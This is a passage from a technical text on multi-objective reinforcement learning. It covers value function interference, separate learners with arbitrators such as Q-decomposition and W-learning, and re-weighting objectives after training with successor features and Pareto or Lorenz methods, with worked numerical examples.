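In Space Traders, the Q-values at B are correct averages, but they leave out episodes that ended before reaching B. In a 2024 paper, Vamplew and colleagues describe another way correct averages can mislead, which they call value function interference. It occurs when the utility of an average differs from the utility of the outcomes being averaged.

Their example has three objectives and the utility function

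$$u(x, y, z) = 2x - yz$$

where $y$ and $z$ are always negative. The product makes equal losses worse than unequal ones, since losses of 1 and 5 subtract 5, while losses of 3 and 3 subtract 9. One action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. The other always yields (8, −3, −3).

| Vector | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (7, −1, −5) | 14 − 5 | 9 |
| (7, −5, −1) | 14 − 5 | 9 |
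| Their average, (7, −3, −3) | 14 − 9 | 5 |
| (8, −3, −3) | 16 − 9 | 7 |

The first action is worth 9 every time, so it is the right choice under ESR. But the agent's table stores only the average outcome, which is worth 5, so the agent picks the second action and gets 7. That choice would be correct under SER. With maximin, the agent makes the opposite error and overrates actions with lopsided outcomes.

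Vamplew and colleagues tested this with a range of learning and exploration rates, running 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Very high learning rates worked because they keep the entry close to the latest outcome, which is worth 9 by itself. In a larger random task, such rates would make the estimates too unstable to be useful.

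### The same error without chance

The problem can occur even in a deterministic task, where SER and ESR coincide. Vamplew and colleagues showed this with a three-state task. From state A, action 1 leads to B and action 2 leads to C. At B, action 1 yields (7, −1, −5) and action 2 yields (7, −5, −1). At C, action 1 yields (8, −3, −3) and action 2 yields (0, −5, −5), which has a utility of −25. There are no other rewards.

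The agent should go to B and take either action there, for a utility of 9. Because the two actions tie, a standard Q-learning agent picks one at random each time. Over many episodes, the entry for going from A to B approaches the average of the two outcomes, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5. The entry for going to C approaches (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7, so the agent learns to go to C.

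If utility is measured for each episode, breaking the tie at random does no harm, because every trip to B is still worth 9. Only the estimate at A is misleading. Under SER, an agent that randomises at B does have a utility of 5, and its mistake is to randomise when always taking the same action would give 9.

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't have this problem, because tied actions have the same value, so it makes no difference which action's value the agent passes back to A. A weighted sum also avoids it, because if two vectors have the same weighted sum, every average of them has that sum too.

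A simple remedy is to break ties by a fixed rule. Vamplew and colleagues compared random tie-breaking with two fixed rules, always taking the lower-numbered action or always taking the higher-numbered one. They again varied the learning rate and the exploration rate, running 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination. The agent using the lower-number rule ended with the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials than the agent that broke ties randomly, almost 30% of the total.

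Part of this gain might come from bias, because the lower-number rule also favours action 1 at A, which leads to B. The higher-number rule has the opposite bias, and it still gave the wrong policy in 1,385 fewer trials. The bias therefore accounts for at most about 108 trials, and over 90% of the improvement comes from no longer choosing at random.

Even with fixed tie-breaking, every trial ended with the wrong policy under some settings. Vamplew and colleagues suspect that the agent's preferred action at B keeps changing while it learns. All entries started at (12, 0, 0), better than any real outcome, to encourage exploration. The agent must then try each action several times before its estimate becomes realistic, and meanwhile the two actions at B alternate as the apparent best. Each change moves the entry at A towards a different vector.

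To test this, they made action 2 at B slightly worse by reducing its first component by $\delta$. The best route through B is still worth 9 and the route through C is still worth 7, so without interference the change should not affect how often the agent goes to C. But the agent found the best policy in almost all trials with $\delta$ = 0.0001, and in all trials with a larger $\delta$. The result confirms that interference was causing the errors. The mechanism is less clear because these agents broke ties at random, and reducing one action's value both removes exact ties and shortens the period in which the preferred action changes.

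Agents that use neural networks may be more vulnerable. Vamplew and colleagues cite 2022 work by Schaul and others, which found that the preferred actions of common deep Q-learning agents change extremely often during training.

### Remedies and their costs

Interference arises because an average discards the individual outcomes. One remedy is distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns how likely each return is, not just the average. For the random action worth 9, it would store both vectors with a probability of 0.5 each, apply $u$ to each and average the results, which gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9. This makes the learning problem much larger, since ten random steps with two outcomes each can produce up to 1,024 different return vectors.

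Storing a distribution at B instead of an average doesn't automatically solve Space Traders, because the distribution covers only the ships that reached B and so leaves out the same failures. Ding and colleagues think the extra information in a distribution could help with both SER and noise, but they didn't test this.

Another remedy for interference, used by Cai and colleagues, is to train on a composite reward: the change in the utility of the accumulated rewards. In the three-state task, both actions at B then have the value 9, and so does the step from A to B, however the agent breaks the tie. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this hides the estimates for each objective and prevents the agent from learning policies for several trade-offs at once. The method also optimises ESR, which is the wrong goal for Space Traders. It favours taking the indirect route both ways, because only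 that policy succeeds on every trip, but this takes 22 units of time when the user could have had a policy that takes 14.5.

For SER, the agent has to evaluate whole policies. It can do this by keeping several vectors at each state, one for every combination of later choices that might turn out best, and choosing among them at the start. Vamplew and colleagues note that this would find the best policy in Space Traders. But after a random transition, existing algorithms don't always identify the action that fits the agent's original choice. The number of vectors also varies from state to state, which ordinary neural networks can't handle. Bryce and colleagues' solution is a search algorithm that requires all the transition probabilities and works only if the number of states is manageable.

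If the user accepts randomness, a mixture of policies does better than any single policy that meets the target. Vamplew and colleagues combine two policies that both return by the indirect route. The agent teleports to B on 65% of trips and flies indirect on the other 35%. On average this gives (0.9025, −13.225), which beats the best deterministic policy on both objectives. With proportions of 80% and 20%, the chance of success would be exactly 88% and the average time only 11.2. However, some trips take 22 units of time and others carry a 15% risk of failure, and many users would prefer a more predictable service.

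Policy search avoids the choice at B by adjusting the policy as a whole, as in the algorithm that Skalse and Abate suggest for SER. Ding explains that a value-based method such as Q-learning derives its actions from learned values, while a policy-based method learns the policy directly and can act without a value function. However, policy-based methods tend to produce random policies, which have the same inconsistency as a mixture. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Röpke and others in which policy-search agents with non-linear utility usually moved towards deterministic policies on their own. The researchers could also enforce determinism when the agent acted.

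Making the policy deterministic only after the search would be risky in Space Traders. If policy search found the 80% and 20% mixture, and the agent then always took the more likely action at each planet, it would teleport to B and take the indirect route back. That policy succeeds only 85% of the time, which is below the user's target.

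## Separate learners and an arbitrator

The agents described so far stored all their objectives in one table and updated them together. A designer can instead give each objective its own learner and add an arbitrator, a rule that uses all the learners' Q-values to pick one action. The learners can have different inputs, different neural networks or even different programmers. But the agent can take only one action at a time, so every learner has to learn from actions that suited other objectives.

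### Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a simple design of this kind. Each learner has its own reward function and, in each state, gives the arbitrator a Q-value for every available action. The arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum. Each learner then updates its own Q-values using the reward it receives for that action.

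Suppose the delivery robot has one learner for parcels and one for letters, and their respective Q-values are (20, 0) for Station Road, (12, 11) for Park Road and (18, 6) for Mill Road. If the learners only recommended actions, the parcels learner would recommend Station Road and the letters learner would recommend Park Road, so the arbitrator could not consider Mill Road. With the Q-values, it can compare the sums (20, 23 and 24) and choose Mill Road, which is the second choice of both learners.

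The choice of learning algorithm matters. Russell and Zimdars show that the whole agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward if each learner uses Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning. Sarsa updates towards the value of the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next, not the highest value available:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\,\big]$$

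The arbitrator chooses $a'$, so every learner uses the same action in its update. Summing the learners' updates gives exactly the Sarsa update for one agent with the summed reward. Sarsa's values include the effects of random exploratory actions, so exploration has to fade out before the policy can become optimal.

Even if the behaviour ends up the same, separate learners can use smaller tables than a single learner. Suppose the robot's task has 100 locations, 10 battery levels and 20 possible loads. A single table needs an entry per action for each of the 20,000 combinations. A battery learner that ignores the load has only 1,000 combinations to cover, and a parcels learner that ignores the battery has 2,000. Russell and Zimdars claim such savings only for some cases. A likely obstacle is that each learner must predict its rewards under the arbitrator's choices. If the robot turns back whenever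 it is fully loaded, the battery learner needs the load as an input too.

A person can also inspect the separate values, which was part of their appeal for Byrnes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) uses the same decomposition to explain decisions in strategy games, with separate values for damage to enemies and to allies.

The guarantee covers only sums, and *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that Q-decomposition can't be used directly when one objective has strict priority over another. Its method first transforms the subtasks so that their values can be added while preserving the priorities.

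### When each learner counts on getting its way

Ordinary Q-learning gives worse results than Sarsa here because each learner updates its estimates as if its own best action will be taken next. The same mistake would have given the delivery robot an estimate of (9, 4) from its second junction. Suppose the robot can go left or right, and rewards are not discounted. Going right gives (6, 6) and ends the episode. Going left gives no reward at first but leads to a second choice, between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

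| Action and learning method | First learner's value | Second learner's value | Sum | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, either method | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Left, separate Q-learning | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Left, Sarsa | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With separate Q-learning, the first learner's value for going left assumes (10, 0) and the second's assumes (0, 10), so the arbitrator goes left and gets a total of 10 instead of 12. The Sarsa row assumes that the arbitrator settles on (10, 0). If it chose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) at random, each learner's value would average 5 and the sum would still be 10.

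The error always goes in the same direction. For any state $s'$,

$$\sum_i \max_{a} Q_i(s',a) \;\geq\; \max_{a} \sum_i Q_i(s',a)$$

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every learner, so the arbitrator overrates states in which the learners' best actions differ.

Such a state can even trap the agent. Suppose the robot stands between two depots, one giving a reward of (10, 0) and the other (0, 10), and can also wait. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each Q-learner values waiting at 9, because it could receive its 10 one step later. The values for waiting sum to 18, compared with 10 for either depot, so the robot waits. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it keeps waiting forever. With $n$ learners, each rewarded at a different depot, this happens whenever $\gamma$ is above $1/n$, which is 0.5 for two learners. Sarsa does not stay trapped, because the value of waiting falls every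 time the robot waits and receives nothing.

Russell and Zimdars called the false assumption the "illusion of control", and later researchers called its effect an attractor. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) demonstrates the problem with an agent that divides its confidence among several ethical theories, each with its own learner. In one task, the agent must lie to a guard before it can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large man into its path.

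Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utilitarian learner values the push at 10, and a duty-based learner values the lie at −1 and the push at −20. Before the lie, the first learner's estimate assumes that the agent will push, and the second's assumes that it won't. The values for lying therefore sum to 10 − 1 = 9, and the agent lies. At the next step, the values for pushing sum to 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent leaves the man alone. This outcome is worse than doing nothing under the duty-based theory and no better under the utilitarian one. In the paper's experiments, agents using Q-learning often ended this way, while agents using a method based on Sarsa never did.

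### Who gets control

The simplest alternative to adding the learners' Q-values is to give control to the learner with the highest single Q-value. In the three-road example, the parcels learner takes control because it has a Q-value of 20 for Station Road. The other learner's loss does not affect the choice. If Park Road were worth 19 parcels, the robot would still take Station Road, giving up eleven letters for one more parcel.

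Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, had learners compete for control of a robot on a different basis. A learner's claim to control, its W-value, reflects how much it loses when another learner is in charge. Let $a_i$ be the action that learner $i$ prefers. When another learner wins and the robot takes that learner's action, learner $i$ compares what it expected from $a_i$ with what it got:

$$W_i(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i(s) + \alpha\,\Big[\,Q_i(s,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b)\big)\Big]$$

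Suppose the parcels learner is in charge at first and the robot takes Station Road. The letters learner loses 11 each time, so its W-value climbs towards 11 until the letters learner takes over. The robot then takes Park Road, and the parcels learner loses 20 − 12 = 8. Its W-value climbs only to 8, so the letters learner stays in charge. The learners need no information about one another and can even have different sets of actions.

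W-learning never selects Mill Road, because the robot always takes the action that some learner values most. The update also contains $\max_b$, so each learner measures its loss as if it would choose every action from the next step on. Humphrys later argued in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that designers wasted information by using Q-values only to find the best action. The values also show how much a learner would lose under each alternative, and so which actions it could accept as a compromise.

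Another approach is to follow the learner whose estimates are most reliable. This makes sense when the objectives are different measures of the same goal, such as progress towards an exit. It makes less sense when objectives conflict, because predicting exactly how many letters each road will bring doesn't make letters more important than parcels.

### Rewards without a common scale

All the rules except the last compare numbers from different learners. This is reasonable if a designer has split one reward into parts, because the parts have the same units. It is harder to justify if the rewards come from different people. Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a home entertainment system that picks television programmes and that each resident rewards by turning a dial. A resident who gives rewards twice as large as everyone else's should not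 get twice as much control.

In the three-road example, doubling the rewards for letters would make the agent take the road that the letter learner prefers under each of the first three rules below. Doubling has no effect under the last rule, which first rescales each learner's values so that its worst action gets 0 and its best gets 1.

| Rule | Road chosen | Road chosen if letter rewards double |
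|---|---|---|
| Highest single value | Station Road | Park Road |
| Largest loss if overruled | Park Road | Park Road |
| Largest sum | Mill Road | Park Road |
| Largest sum after rescaling | Mill Road | Mill Road |

Rescaling prevents this kind of manipulation, but it lets an option that nobody would choose affect which option wins. If we add a dead-end road that yields (0, 0), the parcels learner's worst value drops from 12 to 0. Park Road's rescaled value for parcels then rises from 0 to 0.6, while Mill Road's rises only from 0.75 to 0.9. Park Road now has the highest sum, 1.6 against about 1.45 for Mill Road, although neither road has changed.

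If each learner's values are meaningful only as a ranking of the actions, arbitration is a voting problem, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. With at least three actions, no rule for combining rankings can meet all four of these conditions: it works for every possible set of rankings, it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two actions only by how the learners rank those two, and no single learner always decides. Rescaling violates the third condition, as the dead-end example shows. Someone has to give up a condition or decide how much each learner's values count relative to the others'. That decision is a judgement about what matters, and it can't be learned from the learners' separate rewards.

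Rescaling also exaggerates trivial differences. Far from any wall, the values of a learner for avoiding collisions may differ by only a thousandth, but rescaling stretches them to the full range from 0 to 1. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017) addresses this by multiplying each learner's rescaled values by a weight based on the expected sum of the absolute values of its future rewards. The weight rises as the agent approaches a reward or a penalty.

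Tajmajer's motivating example is less convincing. A vacuum cleaner faces a wall and can turn left, go straight or turn right. The learner that is supposed to avoid collisions has rescaled values of (0, 0.6, 1), and the other learner has (1, 0.5, 0). The sums are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the robot drives into the wall. If the first learner's values were accurate, driving into the wall would be its worst action, with a rescaled value of 0, and could not have the highest sum.

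In a simulation, the cleaner had to avoid collisions, collect dirt and keep its battery charged, with a separate network for each objective. Tajmajer trained six agents with the extra weights and six without, giving the three objectives equal priority. The extra weights lowered the average total reward from −38.5 to −75.9 and raised the penalty for collisions from 61.0 to 88.4. Tajmajer then changed the priorities without retraining and reports that, compared with each version's own starting point, the version with the weights did better in seven of nine settings. The version without them had the higher total reward in five of the nine.

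### Limited votes

Shelton takes a different route and limits each source of reward to the same number of votes. Source $s$ divides one unit of effort among all the situations the agent can observe, with $\alpha_s(x)$ going to situation $x$. There it votes for the actions in proportions $v_s(x,a)$, which also add up to 1. The agent's policy is the average vote, weighted by effort:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)\, v_s(x,a)}{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)}$$

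The algorithm estimates from experience the best policy for each reward source and how important each situation is for that source. A separate constant absorbs the scale of the rewards, so doubling them changes neither estimate. The algorithm then adjusts each source's votes to get the best result for that source, given the other sources' votes, until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where changing only one source's votes would not improve the result for that source.

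The algorithm has to store each source's preferences separately from its votes. Suppose one source's preference is for action 1 only, and a second source's is for an even mix of actions 1 and 2. The second source votes entirely for action 2 to offset the first. If the first source leaves and the votes stay the same, the agent takes action 2 every time instead of mixing the two actions evenly. The algorithm can use the stored preferences to calculate new votes.

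Shelton tested the method on a task with two loops that meet at a central state. Each loop has a one-way door, and two sources each reward the agent for passing through a different door. An agent trained on the sum of the rewards can do equally well by circling one loop forever, so it has no reason to visit the other. Averaging the two sources' ideal policies also works badly. On the upper path, one policy goes left and the other goes right, so the agent wanders at random and spends most of its time near the centre.

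With limited votes, both sources cast most of their votes in the central state, where they disagree and the choice matters most. The agent picks a loop at random there and then moves quickly around it. As with the coin toss between two roads under SER, no single reward can make this mixture better than both loops.

The equilibrium ensures that a source can't gain by changing its votes while the other votes stay fixed. This doesn't quite establish Shelton's further claim that no source could do better by lying about its rewards, because a source that misrepresented its preferences would cause the algorithm to change the other votes too. The method also models each source as having one ideal policy, which Shelton acknowledges is too simple for tasks with several equally good solutions.

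### Four needs and four networks

In all these designs, the arbitrator has to resolve conflict between learners, but that conflict may also help an agent learn. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using the task of homeostasis, which means keeping bodily variables such as blood sugar near their target levels.

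The simulated animal lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different location. It sees the nine cells around it and the levels of its four internal variables. Each variable starts at 0.5, has a target of 5, and drops by 0.004 per step unless the animal finds the matching resource. Training lasts for one life of 30,000 steps, so the animal has to learn while these variables fall.

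The researchers compared a single deep Q-network, which chooses among four moves, with a modular agent that has a separate network for each of four needs. Both had about 1.09 million trainable parameters. Every network in the modular agent sees all the inputs but receives a reward only for its own need. The agent adds the four networks' Q-values for each move and takes the move with the highest sum.

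In the first experiment, Dulberg and colleagues varied how long the single-network and modular agents explored. Both agents started by moving at random, and the share of random moves fell to 1% over periods ranging from one step to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer exploration. The modular agent did about equally well in all cases, and with almost no imposed exploration it matched or beat the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one network steers the agent towards food, the others learn about places they would not have led it to.

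Halfway through training in the second experiment, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, a level the agents had never encountered. The single network lost control of the other three variables and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. Each result was based on 50 trained agents of each type.

The comparison favours the single network in one respect, since the researchers chose the discount factor of 0.5 because it worked best for that network. But the two agents also had different goals. Let $d_i$ be the distance of variable $i$ from its target. The single network's reward is the reduction in

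$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}$$

while each separate network's reward is the reduction in its own $d_i^2$. The sum of the four separate rewards is therefore not the single network's reward, and the difference matters most in the second experiment. Suppose three variables are each 1 unit off target and the fourth is on target. Correcting one of the three earns the single network about 0.32. If the fourth variable is stuck at 20, it is 15 units off, $D$ is about 225, and the same correction earns only about 0.002. The separate network responsible for that variable earns 1 in both cases.

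So the disturbance nearly eliminated the single network's reward for looking after the other needs. The network may have failed because of this formula, rather than because it was one network instead of four. Training it on $d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + d_4^2$ would separate the two explanations. This objection applies less to the first experiment, although the goals differ there too.

The modular agent also uses the ordinary Q-learning target, so each network's values are computed as if that network will choose the next action. Four such learners would wait forever between the depots in the earlier example, even with a discount factor of 0.5. The animal probably avoids this because its reserves keep falling while it waits. It probably also helps that a network whose variable is near its target level has little left to gain, so the other networks' values can outweigh its own.

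In a longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the same team ran simulations in a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to and coped better with change. They also continued to maintain homeostasis well as the number of needs grew. The team attributes their ability to cope with change and with more needs to the built-in exploration and to more efficient representations inside the networks.

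Other researchers have since mostly discussed the idea. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) says the modular design solved the problem of regulating several variables at once, and notes that the separate networks learn distinct policies. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists the design as an extension of earlier homeostatic models. Neither paper repeats the comparison with a single network.

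## Changing the trade-off after training

If an agent keeps separate values for each objective, in one table or in several learners, a person can change the weights after training and the agent will act on the new ones. A composite reward doesn't seem to allow this. Byrnes liked the approach partly for this reason, and Tajmajer changed the vacuum cleaner's priorities without retraining it. But the new weights may not produce the best behaviour, because vector Q-values depend on the rule the agent was following when it learned them.

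### Old vectors, new weights

Suppose the delivery robot stands at a depot with three roads, and rewards are not discounted. It can take North Road and collect ten parcels, for a reward of (10, 0), or take South Road and collect ten letters, for a reward of (0, 10). East Road leads to a junction where the robot can collect seven parcels, seven letters, or six of each.

The owner trains the robot with weights of 0.9 for parcels and 0.1 for letters. At the junction, seven parcels score 6.3, while six parcels and six letters score 6, so the robot learns to take the seven parcels, and the entry for East Road becomes (7, 0).

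The owner then switches to equal weights. The old table gives North Road and South Road 5 each and East Road 3.5, so the robot takes one of the first two and gets 5. It would have got 6 by going east and collecting six of each. If it had started at the junction, it would have chosen correctly, because its entries there are accurate under any weights. It never gets there, because the entry for East Road is still based on the robot taking the seven parcels.

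Re-weighting does not make the robot do worse under the owner's new weights. By a theorem of Richard Bellman, an agent that always picks the action with the highest value under its old policy does at least as well as that policy. The old policy always went north, which is worth 5 under equal weights, and the re-weighted robot also gets 5. The old vectors are also a reasonable starting point for more training. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) describes earlier work by Natarajan and Tadepalli in which the agent resumes learning from the best stored policy when the weights change.

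### A library of policies

The robot would have done better if it had also remembered how a less parcel-minded robot behaves at the junction. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the step:

$$r(s,a,s') = \boldsymbol{\phi}(s,a,s') \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

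The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of these features that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$:

$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \boldsymbol{\phi}_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

If each feature is the reward for one objective, the successor features are the vector Q-value. According to Mertens and colleagues, *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) showed that the successor-feature and multi-objective frameworks are equivalent when the utility function is linear.

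The agent stores successor features for several policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. When it gets new weights, it scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\, \max_i\; \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot \mathbf{w}$$

This is generalised policy improvement. Suppose the robot has stored a parcels policy, a letters policy and a balanced policy, which differ in what they would collect at the junction:

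| Road | Parcels policy | Letters policy | Balanced policy | Best score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Road | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 5 |
| South Road | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 5 |
| East Road | (7, 0) | (0, 7) | (6, 6) | 6 |

The best outcomes from the depot are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). With equal weights they score 5, 5 and 6, so the robot goes east. At the junction it applies the rule again and collects six of each.

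Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. If the stored values may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\geq\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 can reduce the return by up to 2. The combined policy can also score higher than every policy in the library. If the robot has only the parcels and letters policies and starts at the junction, it collects six of each and scores 6, while either stored policy would score 3.5. From the depot, however, the estimate for East Road based on the same two policies is 3.5, so the robot chooses a route that scores 5. This is as good as the best policy in its library, as guaranteed, but it is not the best route available.

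A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, the loss under new weights $\mathbf{w}$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector. This matches the intuition that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has already solved, but the bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$, no errors, new weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a stored policy for (0.6, 0.4), it permits a loss of about 2.8, when no policy can be worth more than about 7.1.

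The first theorem concerns ordinary Q-values and would hold for any single reward. The agent uses linearity one step earlier, when it evaluates each old policy under the new weights. The expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, so the agent only has to multiply its stored vectors by $\mathbf{w}$. As *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) notes, one model can then evaluate a policy under every objective in the linear family. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to rewards that no weighted sum of the features matches exactly.

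In the first experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal and could pick up three classes of objects on the way. The reward for each class, between −1 and 1, changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The agent's average return was more than double that of a rival method that also reused old policies, and the rival earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. These agents kept learning during each task, so the result mostly shows that a library of policies speeds up learning. A second experiment is closer to pure re-weighting. A simulated arm trained to reach four of 12 targets. As it trained, it also got better at reaching the other eight, though it had learned no policies for them.

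### Learning every useful policy in advance

A library covers some weights better than others. Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm, convex hull value iteration, finds an optimal policy for every set of weights at once. For each action it stores a set of vectors instead of one:

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\; \text{hull} \bigcup_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

The hull operation keeps only the vectors that are best for some choice of weights. At the robot's junction, it keeps (7, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 7). The seven-parcel vector, for example, is best if parcels have a weight above about 0.86. East Road therefore gets all three vectors. At the depot, (10, 0) beats (7, 0) and (0, 10) beats (0, 7), which leaves (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10). Of these, (6, 6) is best for any parcel weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

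In Barrett and Narayanan's example, a guinea pig in a maze can reach hay, carrot or one of two mixtures, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). No other option Pareto-dominates the last mixture, but no weights make it the best choice, so their algorithm drops it. Once the algorithm has finished, it can give the optimal policy for new weights without further learning.

One test of the algorithm used a grid where an agent fetches two resources and has a 10% chance of being attacked each time it steps on one of two enemy squares. With three objectives (the two resources and avoiding attacks), only six policies were optimal for at least one choice of non-negative weights. One fetched both resources by going straight through both enemy squares, and another fetched only the first resource and avoided every enemy. Computation time rises steeply with the number of objectives. If a set contains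 $n$ vectors and there are $d$ objectives, each update takes up to about $n^{2\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ times as long as in ordinary learning. With six vectors and five objectives, an update could take up to about 1,300 times as long.

The hull also discards policies like the one for the treasure worth 50, which no weighted sum selects. Pareto Q-learning (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) belongs to a family of methods that keep every non-dominated vector. *A Temporal Difference Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ruiz-Montiel, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz, 2017) describes a version called MPQ-learning. If an action has two stored vectors and the next state has two, combining every old vector with every new one gives four, and the sets soon become unmanageable. MPQ-learning instead links each vector to the vector in each next state that supports it, and updates it only from those vectors.

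To act, the agent follows the links from a vector that the user picks once, at the start. A robot whose owner picks (6, 6) at the depot goes east, following the link to (6, 6) at the junction. Because it doesn't choose a new vector at every step, it can't drift to another goal as the submarine did. If learning is incomplete and a link points to a vector that has since been discarded, the agent has to choose again.

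The Pareto front can be too large to keep in full. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, recall a task with $N$ two-way decisions and $2^N$ Pareto-optimal results of the form $(x,\ 2^N - 1 - x)$. Twenty decisions produce over a million results. They all lie on a straight line, so someone who uses weighted sums needs only the two at the ends, but someone with other preferences might want any of them.

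Their remedy is to keep only the fair ones. They sort the components of a vector from smallest to largest and take running totals, which gives its Lorenz vector:

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \big(v_{(1)},\ v_{(1)}+v_{(2)},\ \dots,\ v_{(1)}+\dots+v_{(d)}\big)$$

One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. For the robot, (10, 0) and (0, 10) both become (0, 10), and (6, 6) becomes (6, 12), so only (6, 6) remains. The rule makes sense when the objectives are equally important benefits to different groups of people, measured on one scale, but it would make little sense for parcels and hours of charge. It can still leave lopsided results. For example, (8, 0) and (3, 4) become (0, 8) and (3, 7), and neither dominates, because (8, 0) has the larger total.

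### One network for all weights

Both kinds of set become unwieldy in large environments, where the agent needs neural networks. Training one network per weighting is wasteful, since similar weights often call for similar behaviour. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) describes methods that share information between problems with similar weights. In 2019, Abels and others, and separately Yang and others, trained a single network that takes the weights as an input. The weights vary at random during training, and afterwards a user can enter the weights they want.

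The network avoids the depot mistake if it has learned that East Road leads to six of each under equal weights. But for weights it wasn't trained on, its output is only an estimate based on similar weights, without the guarantee a library provides.

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, try to improve those guesses by training on more goals than the user will ask for. One of their networks turns a reward function into a code $\mathbf{z}$, and another predicts a vector $\mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})$ whose dot product with $\mathbf{z}$ is the Q-value. To change the weights on the objectives, they compute a new code from recorded steps. An existing method of this type did poorly, probably because it explored without regard to the objectives, so they used randomly drawn weights to guide exploration. They report better results than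 earlier multi-objective methods, especially when training included few different weights.

Chen and colleagues use only weighted sums, citing a 2023 result by Lu and others that weighted sums can reach the entire Pareto front. This doesn't conflict with Deep Sea Treasure, because they allow random policies. If the submarine can toss a coin to choose between the nearest and largest treasures, the treasure worth 50 is no longer Pareto-optimal.

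### Transport lines for up to ten groups

Michailidis and colleagues compared several of these approaches on the problem of planning a public transport line. The agent lays the line across a grid map of a city, moving to one of eight neighbouring cells at each step. The map of Xi'an has 841 cells and allows 20 steps, and the map of Amsterdam has 1,645 cells and allows 10. The researchers divided the cells into two to ten groups by house price. Each group is an objective, and its reward is the share of its travel demand that the new stretch of line satisfies.

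One baseline, GPI-LS, trains a network for different weighted sums. The other, a Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN), takes as input the return vector the user wants and learns by imitating the best recorded episodes. The proposed method, the Lorenz Conditioned Network (LCN), works like PCN but favours recorded episodes close to the Lorenz-optimal ones. Two variants aim at a single reference point, which LCN-Redist sets by splitting the largest total found so far equally among the groups, and LCN-Mean sets by averaging the Lorenz-optimal results.

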